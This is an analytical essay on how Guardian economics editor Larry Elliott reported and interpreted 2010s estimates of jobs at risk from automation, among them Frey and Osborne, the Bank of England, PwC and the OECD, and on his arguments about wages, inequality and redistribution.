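# Larry Elliott on robots, jobs and the automation forecasts of the 2010s

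## The job-loss estimates and how Elliott reported them

Larry Elliott is a British journalist who was economics editor of the Guardian from 1996 to 2024, according to the author's note on his New Statesman essay *The EU is not what you think it is*. When he retired from the post, his friend Richard Murphy wrote in *When it had a choice, the world preferred zombie capitalism* (Tax Research UK, 2024) that Elliott would continue as a commentator.

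Elliott's last decade as editor coincided with a run of studies that quantified an old fear, technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness that sets in when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. He covered two of these studies as news and returned to the subject in his columns. Nearly all the numbers are at-risk estimates, which give the share or number of jobs that machines could technically do. They are not forecasts of how many jobs will disappear, although headlines have often treated them that way. The most famous estimate, from which most of the others derive, is that 47% of jobs in the United States are at risk.

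### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked how many existing US jobs computers and robots could take over with the technology then foreseeable. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and Michael Osborne works on machine learning, both at Oxford University. They were the first to put a figure on the future risk, according to *Robot-proof* (2019), an article from the Oxford Martin School, where Frey runs a research programme on the future of work.

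Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, an online service of the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do and what skills they need. It listed 903 detailed occupations. They merged some of these to match the categories in official employment statistics and dropped those with no O\*NET data. This left 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of US employment.

Then they labelled 70 of the 702 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the O\*NET description of each job and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform its tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought all of its tasks could be automated and 0 if not. They labelled 37 of the 70 occupations 1.

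A statistical classifier handled the rest. Frey and Osborne described each occupation with nine O\*NET scores, which stood for three "bottlenecks", things that machines did badly in 2013. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. From the 70 labelled occupations the classifier learned which combinations of scores went with a 1 and which with a 0. It was a Gaussian process classifier, a kind that can fit curved relationships as well as straight lines. For any occupation it estimates a hidden quantity *f*, which one can think of as automatability, and converts it into a probability:

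*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of zero gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives about 88%.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different random halves. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.894, against 0.827 for a simpler linear model. This good score shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine variables. But if the labellers were wrong about a whole type of job, a classifier that reproduced their mistake would score just as well.

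Finally, Frey and Osborne calculated that 47% of US jobs in 2010 were in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Another 19% were in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in those below 30%. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff, factory workers, and many service and sales workers, such as cashiers. Economists can call this an occupation-based estimate because it gives everyone in an occupation, such as all truck drivers, the same probability.

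### How much the 47% can bear

Frey and Osborne wrote in the paper that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they considered only jobs that existed in 2010, not new kinds of work. Five years later, tired of reading that they had forecast an employment apocalypse, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote more bluntly in *Automation and the future of work* that "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They pointed out that agriculture employed over 40% of the American workforce in 1900 and now employs under 2%. They argued that somebody who had tried the same exercise in 1900 would probably have arrived at a similar figure, which would have been a fair measure of the coming change without implying that two in five workers would end up out of work.

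In an interview with the New Statesman, Frey also distinguished jobs at higher risk of automation from jobs that will be automated. He said that whether jobs are automated depends on how keen businesses are to automate and on social, political and economic factors that are hard to predict (Williams, 2020, *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

This is a fair account of most of the paper. But Frey and Osborne also wrote that the jobs at risk could go "perhaps over the next decade or two", and that their probability scale could be read as "a rough timeline", with the high-probability occupations going relatively soon. In the 2020 interview Frey called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Journalists were careless to treat the 47% as a forecast, but Frey and Osborne had given them some encouragement.

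In *Behind the headline number* (2019), Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, accept that Frey and Osborne were estimating technical potential but argue that the estimate may still be wrong. They mainly criticise the hand-labelling of occupations. The experts marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for instance, although the O\*NET task list for that occupation includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and supervising audits. Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined several experts' opinions into one label. The experts were also told to assume that data would be available, but people in skilled desk jobs often collect it themselves. Of the thirteen skilled, non-routine desk jobs that the experts marked as automatable, twelve score average or above on "getting information".

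Coelli and Borland wrote in 2019 that interpreting information usually lay outside what AI would take over, and language models have made that hard to maintain. Their other criticisms don't depend on the state of the technology. Across the full set of occupations, Frey and Osborne's probabilities rise with dexterity and cramped working conditions, both of which are supposed to protect a job from automation. Nothing in the method justifies setting the cut-off for high risk at 70%, either. By Coelli and Borland's count, a cut-off of 50% would have put 64% of US employees at high risk, and a cut-off of 90% would have put 31%. They also checked the probabilities against changes in employment by occupation between 2013 and 2018, and found that the probabilities added nothing useful once one knew whether an occupation was routine or non-routine, manual or cognitive.

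Frey's distinction between "at risk" and "will be automated" does not answer these points, and he did not present it as doing so. The 2018 article came out before Coelli and Borland's paper, and in the 2020 interview he was defending his method against the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey. His claim that people misread the 47% is compatible with Coelli and Borland's claim that it rests on thin evidence. It seems best to treat the number as a record of what a group of specialists believed about computers in 2013, which a classifier then extended to the rest of the workforce.

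### Haldane's 15 million

On 12 November 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, gave a speech to the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions. Elliott's report in the Guardian that day, "Robots threaten 15m UK jobs, says Bank of England's chief economist", led with the Bank's calculation that up to 15m jobs in Britain were at risk.

The Bank based its figure on the same probabilities as the 47% but calculated it differently. Its staff matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to UK occupations. *Labour's share* (Haldane, 2015) reported that 35% of UK employment had a probability of automation above 66%, 28% had a probability between 33% and 66%, and 37% had a probability below 33%. To get its figure, the Bank multiplied the number of people in each occupation by that occupation's probability and added up the products, rather than counting the jobs in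 the top band.

Round numbers show what difference this makes. Suppose there are 30 million jobs, with a third of them in each band, and take the midpoint of each band as its probability, which gives roughly 83%, 50% and 17%:

(10m × 0.83) + (10m × 0.50) + (10m × 0.17) = 15m

Frey and Osborne's method would ignore the two lower bands and count every job in the top band as a whole job at risk, which gives 10 million. With the Bank's actual shares instead of equal thirds, the two totals are about 14.8 million and 10.5 million, so the simplification makes very little difference.

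The 15 million is therefore an expected total, while the 47% is the share of people who work in high-risk occupations. Using rounded figures, about 5 million of the 15 million come from jobs with a middling chance of automation, and nearly 2 million from jobs with a fairly low one. For the US, Haldane's method gives 80 million jobs, which is about 58% of the employment in Frey and Osborne's data, not the 47% in high-risk occupations. The words "up to" are also confusing, because they suggest a maximum, and an expected total is an average that the true number could exceed. But the words are Haldane's, and it is hard to blame a reporter for repeating them.

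Elliott's omissions matter more. Haldane spent the early part of the speech arguing that machines displace workers but also make goods cheaper, which raises real incomes and creates demand for other goods and for people to make them. Over 250 years this new demand for workers had kept up with the displacement: about half the British population was in work in 2015, much as in the early nineteenth century. Shortly after giving the 15 million figure, he warned that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic" and repeated that rising incomes had in the past created new industries that needed new workers. Elliott reported neither the warning nor the remarks about new jobs, and he didn't mention Frey and Osborne, whom Haldane credited by name.

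In Elliott's defence, Haldane's speech contained warnings as well as reassurance. Haldane said that smarter machines might leave less and less room for skills that only humans have, and that large-scale unemployment or under-employment would become more likely if workers could no longer protect themselves by learning new skills. He also thought that the low-paid were most at risk, and that technology was already hollowing out the labour market, with middle-paid jobs shrinking as a share of the total while high-paid and low-paid ones grew. Elliott held much the same view, and he reported only the half of the speech that he found more convincing.

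The Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), the news release for the speech, turned early to the centuries-old argument over technological unemployment. Chu (2015), in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*, opened his story for the Independent with the 15 million estimate, as Elliott did. Central Banking's *Haldane charts impact of automation on UK economy* included the point about new opportunities in its first sentence, but the same sentence changed jobs at risk into as many as 15 million people "replaced by robots". A year later Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, cited the estimate again, and the Daily Mail announced that robots were going to "steal" 15 million jobs. Full Fact's *Robots and the future of your job* (2016), a fact-check of that headline, pointed out that the Bank had said only that the jobs could be automated, and that new technology had not caused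 mass unemployment in the long run. Elliott's report had kept the qualifiers "up to" and "at risk".

### PwC's 30% and the OECD's 9%

Sixteen months after the Haldane story, Elliott reported a lower estimate. In "Millions of UK workers at risk of being replaced by robots, study says", published on 24 March 2017, he wrote that more than 10 million UK workers were at high risk of losing their jobs to machines within 15 years. The study was *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), by economists and data analysts at the accountancy and consulting firm PwC. They put 30% of UK jobs, or 10.4 million, at potential high risk by the early 2030s.

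PwC was trying to make sense of a disagreement between earlier studies. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn had published a study through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that only 9% of US jobs and 10% of UK jobs were at high risk. Their task-based estimate started from the tasks that individual workers reported doing, so two people in the same occupation could face different risks. A bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients, for example, is harder to replace than one who only enters figures. Arntz and her colleagues worked out how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to workers' answers in an international survey of adult skills, then used that relationship to calculate a separate probability for each worker. They counted workers with a probability above 70% as being at high risk.

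PwC's team first reproduced this result from the same survey. They then added more data, wrote their own algorithm, and got 30% for the UK and 38% for the US. They agreed that looking at tasks lowers the estimate, but concluded that the OECD study had greatly exaggerated the effect because its method pushed jobs towards a moderate risk. With the cut-off for high risk at 70%, such a method can leave very few jobs above it, even when the average risk has not changed much. A later OECD study, for example, put only 14% of jobs at high risk while giving the median job a 48% probability of automation, as Osborne and Frey pointed out.

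PwC was not alone in doubting the 9%. Coelli and Borland, who were not trying to defend the 47%, thought that the gap between the two figures had little to do with differences between workers in the same occupation. They suspected that the survey, which sorts people into just 39 broad occupational groups, hides real differences between the occupations in each group. Osborne and Frey objected that Arntz and her colleagues had included personal characteristics such as sex, education and income in the calculation, so that a taxi driver with a doctorate came out safer from self-driving cars than one without. The objection seems sound, but it also applies in part to PwC, whose algorithm used workers' education and training. The 9% is probably too low, but it does not follow that 30% is right.

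PwC's March 2017 total was about a third lower than the Bank's 15 million, mostly because the two counted jobs differently. PwC used Frey and Osborne's rule and counted only high-risk jobs. Under a near-identical rule, and assuming a round 30 million jobs, the Bank's 2015 exercise would have produced about 10.5 million, almost exactly PwC's total. A Guardian reader who remembered the 15 million might have concluded instead that the danger had shrunk by a third.

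PwC stressed two caveats to its figure. The first was that much of what was technically possible might happen late or not at all, because hiring people was cheap in Britain, investing in untested machines was risky, and nobody had settled who would pay for accidents involving driverless vehicles. The second was that new jobs would offset the losses, so the net effect on employment "could be either positive or negative". About 6% of UK jobs in 2013 were of a kind that had not existed in 1990, and robotics and AI might account for another 5% or more by the 2030s. That is well short of 30%, but PwC expected a larger gain in jobs as people spent the extra income from higher productivity on health care and other services that are difficult to automate.

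Elliott treated this source more evenly than he had treated Haldane. He reported PwC's expectation that automation would raise productivity and create new jobs, along with its concern that the gains would be unequal. His opening was still firmer than the original. PwC had written that up to 30% of jobs "could potentially be at high risk", but Elliott wrote in his first sentence that more than 10 million workers were at high risk.

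### Elliott's own view of the numbers

Elliott treated the estimates more cautiously in his columns. One from January 2016 cites the 47% as "one estimate", without saying whose. That column, the two news reports and an April 2023 column in which he returned to such studies all omit Frey and Osborne's names. Newspapers normally leave out such names, but here a reader who saw the figures of 15 million British jobs in November and 47% of American jobs in January could easily have taken them for two separate findings that supported each other, when both came from the same 70 hand-labelled occupations.

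By 2023 Elliott openly put little weight on such figures. When he discussed the studies that tried to count the jobs AI would affect, he wrote that "nobody knows for sure". He had good reason for doubt, because an estimate can fall from 64% to 31% when someone changes the cut-off.

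## Why Elliott expected more jobs but worse-paid ones

Elliott set out his view most clearly in "Robots will not lead to fewer jobs", a Guardian column of 20 August 2017. He argued that robots would create more jobs, but that the new jobs might be "less good and less well paid" than the old ones. He thought people should worry about this rather than mass unemployment, and that the weak wage growth of recent years might mean it was already happening.

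### Why he did not expect mass unemployment

Elliott started with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods. He thought they were wrong, because higher productivity leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates work for the people who produce them. If a machine cuts the price of a shirt from £20 to £10, a family that buys ten shirts a year can spend the £100 it saves on restaurant meals, which creates work for cooks. Haldane had made the same argument to the unions in 2015.

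Kallum Pickering, an economist at the bank Berenberg, supplied the next step in the argument. If firms replaced every worker with a robot, they would run out of customers, because robots don't earn or spend money. Automation should therefore stop well short of that point. A writer at National Review, an American conservative magazine, quoted the column at length and recommended it, but was not convinced that the result would be more jobs.

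That doubt seems reasonable. A firm that replaces its staff saves all their wages and loses only the small share of its sales that they bought, so each firm can gain by automating even if firms collectively lose when they all do it. In principle, a small number of rich machine owners could also keep a highly automated economy busy by buying yachts or more machines. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, consider a future in which cheaper and more capable machines strip human expertise of its economic value. They see the central problem as keeping a democracy stable when the labour market no longer gives most adults a decent income.

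Elliott had himself given a reason not to rely too heavily on Pickering. In "The new robot revolution will take the boss's job, not the gardener's", a column from January 2017, he wrote that the workers who made cars and washing machines in the last great wave of technological change could also afford to buy them. He credited full-employment policies, capital controls, progressive income tax and strong unions. On his account, governments and unions had to create the mass market, and firms are not guaranteed one in the next wave.

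Even where Pickering's argument works, it concerns the number of jobs and doesn't address what they pay. Someone who loses a job at £40,000 and takes another at £20,000 is still employed and still a customer, but has less to spend. The second half of Elliott's column is about workers in this position.

### Joshi's three workers

The idea that technology was hurting the middle class in particular was familiar by 2017. Autor and Dorn (2013) had titled an article *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*, and John Judis quoted similar claims from The Economist and Vox in an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Elliott took his version from Dhaval Joshi, an economist at the investment research firm BCA Research.

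Joshi imagined an economy with three kinds of worker: a well-paid innovator, a manufacturer in the middle and a low-paid animal tender. When a machine takes over one job, the person who did it can find another, so employment doesn't have to fall. The outcome depends on whether the new job pays more or less than the old one.

In an invented example, the innovator earns £100,000, the manufacturer £40,000 and the animal tender £20,000, a total of £160,000. If a machine takes over the animal care and the tender retrains as a second manufacturer, total pay rises to £180,000 and nobody earns less than £40,000. If a machine takes over the manufacturing instead and the manufacturer becomes a second animal tender, all three people still have jobs, but total pay falls to £140,000 and the middle earner's pay halves.

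In the second scenario, output rises from £160,000 to £180,000, because the machine still produces £40,000 worth of goods and there is now an extra £20,000 worth of animal care. If the innovator owns the machine, the innovator's income rises to £140,000, and part of it can pay for the second animal tender. This answers Pickering's question about who would buy the output, but the answer would not reassure the manufacturer.

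The example unrealistically holds wages and prices fixed. A second animal tender might drive down the pay of the first, and cheaper manufactured goods would let everyone buy more with their wages. But the example does show that pay can fall even with full employment. To judge which scenario is more likely, Joshi needed a theory of which jobs machines will take.

### Moravec's paradox

Elliott used Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning tasks are easy for machines while everyday perception and movement are hard. AI researchers noticed this in the 1980s, among them Hans Moravec, who wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Elliott illustrated the paradox by saying you would choose a computer to beat Magnus Carlsen, the world chess champion,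 and a human to clean the pieces afterwards.

Joshi attributed the paradox to evolution, which has had far longer to refine very old skills such as perception and mobility than recent ones such as logic and algebra. The old skills are therefore more intricate than they feel. Nearly everyone has them, which helps to explain why they pay so little. Skill with logic is scarcer and pays better, but computers are also good at it. Joshi concluded that AI would replace middle-income jobs and leave people with lower-income ones, as in the second scenario.

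The argument is weakest where it moves from automating skills to eliminating jobs, because most jobs need several skills. The National Review writer gave radiologists as an example. Software from a start-up called Arterys could read a heart scan in 15 seconds, against 45 minutes for a person, but radiologists spend only about half the day examining images. They might well keep their jobs, but the writer asked what they would then earn. If their pay fell, their work would become worse paid without anyone having to move into a job such as dog walking.

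Some low-paid jobs are at risk too. The same article cited an analysis that put 7.5 million American retail jobs at high risk of automation, including those of many of the country's 3.5 million cashiers. Shops could replace cashiers without building a robot as dexterous as a person, by having customers scan their own goods or by removing the checkout altogether.

### The evidence he offered

Elliott cited research by Christian Siegel, an economist at the University of Kent, which found that the job market had been polarising since the 1950s. Bárány and Siegel used US census and survey data from 1950 to 2007 in the underlying paper, *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (2017). They divided occupations into manual, routine and abstract, which roughly correspond to low, middle and high pay. Routine work's share of total hours fell by 19.8 percentage points over the period, and routine workers'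 wages fell relative to those of the other two groups.

This is good evidence of hollowing out, but weaker evidence that the replacement jobs are worse. Of the 19.8 points that routine work lost, abstract work gained 16.8 and manual work only 3.0. Counting from 1960, abstract work gained 13.5 points and manual work 5.7, so most of the growth was still at the top. These figures are shares of the workforce and do not track individuals. A redundant machinist may have become a cleaner while somebody else's daughter became a manager. Even so, anyone who had predicted in 1950 that low-paid work would replace most of the lost routine jobs would have been wrong.

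Bárány and Siegel also doubted that computers were the main cause, since computers cannot explain a trend that began in the 1950s. They argued that productivity rose faster in manufacturing than in services, while people kept wanting both. Workers therefore moved into both low-paid and high-paid services, where employers had to raise wages relative to manufacturing to attract them. They estimated that this accounts for 62% to 99% of the change in the sectors' shares of employment. If they are right, hollowing out can happen without Moravec's paradox.

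Their paper also has no bearing on mass unemployment, because its model assumes that everybody works full time and so rules out technological unemployment. *Automation will not lead to fewer jobs…*, the University of Kent's notice about Elliott's column, might wrongly suggest that Siegel's research had settled whether automation will cause mass unemployment.

Elliott pointed to an odd combination in Britain of low unemployment and weak pay growth. The unemployment rate in April to June 2017 was 4.4%, the lowest since 1975, but average weekly pay was only 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the ONS (2017), the national statistics office. After inflation, pay had fallen by 0.5%. Economists expect pay to rise faster when unemployment is low, a relationship they call the Phillips curve. Elliott thought the apparent breakdown of this relationship was easier to understand if former analysts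 and machine operators were now working as dog walkers and waiting staff.

The pay figure cannot confirm this. The ONS does not adjust it for changes in the make-up of the workforce, so a shift into low-paid jobs would lower it. But the figure would be just as low if everybody stayed in the same job and employers gave small rises. *Don't blame the robots*, from the research institute ISER at the University of Essex, describes a better test, which requires separate figures for each skill level rather than one national average. If technology is reducing demand for mid-skill workers, both their numbers and their wages should fall relative to those of higher- and lower-skilled workers.

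Other details in the same ONS release fit Elliott's picture badly. Most of the year's increase in employment came from women in full-time work, and the number of people on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no minimum hours, fell by 20,000. Full-time jobs can be badly paid, so this doesn't refute him. The timing of the pay stagnation is a bigger problem for his view. Regular pay after inflation was £473 a week in March 2008 and £459 in June 2017, which suggests that the financial crisis had a lot to do with the stagnation. The Resolution Foundation's *Robot wars* (2016) did find that middle-paid jobs had shrunk as a share of UK employment and that routine occupations had tended to decline. It also described a "filling in" of the middle, which it said people often overlook.

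Elliott's American evidence, again from Joshi, was that bars and restaurants had for many years been the fastest-growing part of the job market. Bloomberg View's *Factories Are Still Giving Way to Restaurants* (2017), published two weeks before Elliott's column, reported that bars and restaurants supplied more than a quarter of the jobs added in July. Their hourly pay was 56.7% of the private-sector average, so Elliott was right that badly paid work was growing quickly.

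Bars and restaurants added 313,000 jobs over the year, but other sectors grew too. Professional and technical services added 265,000 and health care 327,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2017). Restaurant pay had also been rising relative to the average, from 52.3% of it in 1990. If many displaced analysts had turned to waiting tables, they would probably have pushed relative pay down. The increase fits better with Bárány and Siegel's account, in which growing demand draws people into services.

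The UCLA Anderson Review describes stronger evidence for Elliott's mechanism, from research comparing careers in parts of the US with many robots and parts with few. In heavily automated areas, wages also fell in shops, health care and construction, among workers whose own jobs had not been automated, as one would expect if displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. Brito and Curl (2020), in *Automation Does Not Kill Jobs. It Increases Inequality*, built a model in which automation mainly lowers the real wages of medium-skilled and low-skilled workers.

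Other economists thought robots were a distraction. EPI, a Washington think tank, argued in 2017 that American pay was weak because policies had shifted power away from low- and middle-wage workers. It added that productivity growth was too low. This is awkward for Elliott, because machines that replace large numbers of workers ought to raise output per worker.

### Whether the boss or the gardener goes first

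Elliott's January 2017 column had gone further than the August one. He wrote that a first army of machines had destroyed well-paid factory jobs and that a second was "about to wipe out well-paid jobs in the service sector". Following Joshi, he thought that cleaners, gardeners, carers, bar staff and cooks were fairly safe. The tasks at risk included calculating insurance premiums, translating English into Mandarin and managing share portfolios, and many of the people who did them had spent years at university.

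Haldane had said nearly the opposite in 2015, when he named the low-paid as most at risk. PwC, two months after Elliott's column, rated less educated workers as more exposed than graduates. Both drew on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Coelli and Borland noticed that these rise with the dexterity a job requires, although they should fall if Moravec was right. Elliott therefore had a decent reason to disagree with the studies he reported, at least about gardeners and cleaners. He had less reason to disagree about cashiers, since a machine that adds up a bill is much easier to build than one that makes a bed.

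Elliott's two columns differ slightly on whose jobs are in danger. Portfolio managers earn more than middle-income workers, so if AI took their jobs, the gap between the top and the middle might narrow. Elliott argued in January that humans remained more innovative and entrepreneurial than machines, so a few creative people would still earn a great deal. His forecast of greater inequality depends on this guess about what AI would be unable to do.

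More recent writers have tended to agree with Elliott about which work is exposed. An article from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, says that the most exposed jobs are middle-skill, middle-income ones in the "knowledge" economy, though it also mentions fast-food chains testing AI order-taking and robotic kitchens. In *Why Robots Will NOT Kill Middle Incomes*, Joshi still expects AI to make jobs that rely on IQ obsolete, including many graduate ones, but he has changed his mind about the effect on incomes. He now thinks that people with high emotional intelligence will be in demand to work alongside AI, and that many of their jobs will be middle-income.

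### The Engels pause

The National Review writer's main complaint was that Elliott had dismissed the Luddites too quickly. The writer argued that they were broadly right about their own prospects and their children's, and wrong only about their grandchildren's. Economic historians call this period the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s.

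Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised profits by increasing the demand for capital. Capitalists reinvested those profits, and wages rose quickly once there was enough capital for the new technology.

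Some workers did much worse than the average. Handloom weavers gained at first, when machines made yarn cheap, but lost badly when factories mechanised weaving too, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). Acemoglu and Johnson note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. They think automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related sectors.

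Historians dispute part of this. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data to argue that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as opposed to owners of capital, did not fall in the early nineteenth century. The disagreement is largely about prices. One can write the labour share as

labour share = (*w* / *p*) ÷ (*Y* / *L*)

where *w* is the money wage, *p* the price of what the country produces, *Y* its output and *L* the number of workers. Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought. British products, cotton cloth above all, were getting cheaper relative to workers' shopping, so Allen's method makes wages lag further behind output. With the prices of what Britain produced, Crafts found that the labour share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%.

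By Crafts's figures, the average worker's earnings could buy only 11.6% more in 1820 than in 1770. Crafts attributes most of this weak wage growth to slow productivity growth, and points out that such rapid population growth would once have made wages fall. If so, the early nineteenth century is a poor example of machines enriching their owners at the workers' expense, though workers still waited decades for a substantial rise in real pay.

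Elliott's argument survives most of the objection. His claim about the Luddites was that work would not run out, and it didn't. Decades of poor pay alongside plenty of work are close to what he feared for his own time, and the Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) found that recent decades in the United States roughly fitted that pattern too. But he can't use the Luddites as a reassuring precedent, because the extra spending that creates new jobs may do little for the wages of people already in the workforce. The National Review writer disliked the redistribution Elliott wanted, but agreed with him that a long squeeze on pay could bring political unrest.

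## His case for planning and redistribution, 2016 to 2023

Elliott had warned of political unrest before his 2017 columns. On 24 January 2016, as that year's World Economic Forum in Davos ended, he wrote in "Fourth Industrial Revolution brings promise and peril for humanity" that the political system was not fit to handle the new machines, and that a backlash "could turn very nasty". Two years later the Guardian ran another of his columns under a headline that began "Robots will take our jobs", which is hard to reconcile with the August 2017 headline, "Robots will not lead to fewer jobs". The columns themselves conflict less than their headlines do, but they are not fully consistent.

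### Three myths at Davos

The forum used the term "fourth industrial revolution" for a group of technologies that included smart robots, driverless cars and 3D printing. The first three revolutions had come from steam, electricity and computers. Elliott expected that smart machines would soon be able to replace accountants, estate agents and delivery drivers, and he rejected three common beliefs about the change as myths.

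One of the myths Elliott challenged was that the new technology would matter less than earlier waves, especially the one that brought electricity and the car. He answered that inventions always take time to show their full effect and that many of these were in their infancy. That is a reason to wait and see, but it doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong. He also wrote that it was too early to say the car would prove less important than gene sequencing, which supports the sceptics.

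Elliott also rejected the idea that markets would look after the people whom machines displaced. He called it a fantasy that wealth would trickle down from the rich, or that displaced workers would simply find other jobs that paid as well. He borrowed a comparison from Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. Detroit's three biggest companies had revenues of $250bn in 1990 and employed 1.2 million people, while Silicon Valley's three biggest had revenues of $247bn in 2014 and employed 137,000. Revenue per worker was therefore about $208,000 in Detroit and $1.8m in Silicon Valley. The comparison helps explain how a few founders and shareholders become so rich, but it covers only six companies, so it doesn't establish what happened to jobs in the rest of the economy.

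Elliott also cited the bank UBS, which expected machines to keep replacing low-skilled workers and then to start replacing middle-class ones. A year later, following Joshi, he thought that cleaners, gardeners and cooks were fairly safe. Between 2016 and 2017, his view of whose jobs were at risk changed more than his view of what governments should do.

The last myth was that all would be well if governments shared out the proceeds, perhaps through a citizen's income that let everyone enjoy more leisure. Elliott doubted they would. He thought that sharing the proceeds would be only part of the answer anyway, and quoted the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, on the need for a spiritual response as well as an economic one. Elliott didn't say what that would mean for policy.

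Elliott argued that the inequality of early industrial Britain led, between 1850 and 1950, to wider democracy, trade unions, progressive taxes and welfare. These helped to create the mass market for consumer goods, a point he repeated in January 2017. He thought governments had spent the previous four decades weakening those protections, just before they would be needed again.

### What the 2018 headline left out

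Elliott returned to the subject after Davos in 2018, in "Robots will take our jobs. We'd better plan now, before it's too late". He began with Amazon Go, a shop without checkouts that had just opened in Seattle. Despite the headline, he still thought automation could produce more jobs than it destroyed, provided society shared the benefits and rethought what counts as work.

Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the contradiction between the two headlines may not be Elliott's. But the condition in the text is a real change in his argument. In August 2017 he had expected shoppers to create the new jobs by spending what they saved on cheaper goods. Six months later he thought the jobs depended partly on political decisions. Rethinking what counts as work also makes a net gain in jobs easier to achieve, because a country can add jobs by paying people for things they now do unpaid, such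 as looking after elderly relatives.

### The promise to globalisation's losers

Elliott wanted a plan mainly because of what had happened under globalisation. In the early 1990s, he wrote, its supporters accepted that free movement of goods, people and money would create losers, but said that retraining, better education and a stronger safety net would compensate them. The retraining never happened. Governments failed to raise their education budgets, and some cut them. They also made welfare less generous, and the places that lost their industries never really recovered. At Davos in 2018, Elliott heard the same promises about automation.

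tutor2u's *Plan now because robots will take our jobs* (2018), a note for economics students, summarised him as saying that past attempts at retraining had mostly failed. This differs from what he wrote in a way that matters. If governments tried retraining and it failed, they have little reason to try it again, but if they never paid for it, it might still work.

Elliott borrowed another comparison from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, called automation a second kind of offshoring, which moves work to computers instead of to another country. He noted that the jobs lost to the first kind "were not replaced", and he was not convinced by the historical argument that new work always turns up. He argued that the economy already produced enough for everybody. American household income, shared equally, would have come to about $73,000 per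 household. But most people get their share through a job, and he thought jobs would become scarcer. He expected politics to settle on something like the Scandinavian model, in which markets guide production and governments pay attention to who gets what.

Arthur was gloomier about the number of jobs than Elliott had been in August 2017, and the experience of globalisation doesn't really support him. Steel and textile towns lost jobs that never came back, but British unemployment was low by 2017. According to Prospect, places in the North and Midlands largely replaced their old industries with call centres, shops and warehouses. This fits Elliott's older argument, that people would find work but worse work, better than Arthur's.

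The same is true of the other evidence he cited, *Cities Outlook 2018*, by the urban economics think tank Centre for Cities. It found that 3.6 million jobs in British cities, about one in five, were in occupations very likely to shrink by 2030. The share was almost 30% in Mansfield, Sunderland, Wakefield and Stoke, and under 15% in Oxford and Cambridge. An occupation can shrink without disappearing, so far fewer than 3.6 million people might lose their jobs. *Prospect* missed this when it reported that around one in three jobs in the worst-placed cities were likely to disappear.

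Centre for Cities also expected every city to have more jobs by 2030 than in 2018, although many of the new private-sector jobs outside the South would be low-skilled. Elliott left out the expected growth, much as he had in 2015 left out Haldane's remarks about new jobs. Mentioning it would have weakened the case for alarm but not the case for planning, since the forecast was close to his own prediction.

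### Why he opposed a robot tax

A robot tax is a levy on firms that replace people with machines. Elliott accepted that it would slow automation, but he thought this was the wrong aim for a country with low investment and low productivity. Britain had 33 robots for every 10,000 workers, against 93 in the United States and 213 in Japan. It also had more small and medium-sized AI companies than Germany or France, and he saw no sense in penalising them.

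Elliott drew on *Managing automation*, a paper from the left-leaning think tank IPPR. IPPR also thought that Britain's biggest problem was a shortage of robots. It thought faster automation could make the economy 10% larger by 2030. A third of British companies had seen no rise in productivity since 2000.

The argument is persuasive, but it does not fit well with his August 2017 column, in which he suggested that automation might already be holding down British pay. One robot for every 300 workers could hardly have had that effect. Software, which is not included in robot counts, might have, but Elliott did not distinguish between the two.

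### A citizens' wealth fund

If firms are to automate faster, it matters more who owns the machines. IPPR calculated that the wealthiest tenth of British households held about 77% of shares, while the median household in the poorer half had £400 in financial wealth. Besides education and training, Elliott therefore suggested a citizens' wealth fund, a publicly owned portfolio of assets that pays a dividend to every citizen. If automation raised company profits, everyone would receive some of the gain.

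IPPR listed several ways to finance such a fund. The government could put in the proceeds of asset sales, which official forecasters expected to raise about £54bn by 2023, borrow the money, or earmark a tax on wealth. The most unusual idea was a "scrip tax", which companies pay by issuing new shares to the fund.

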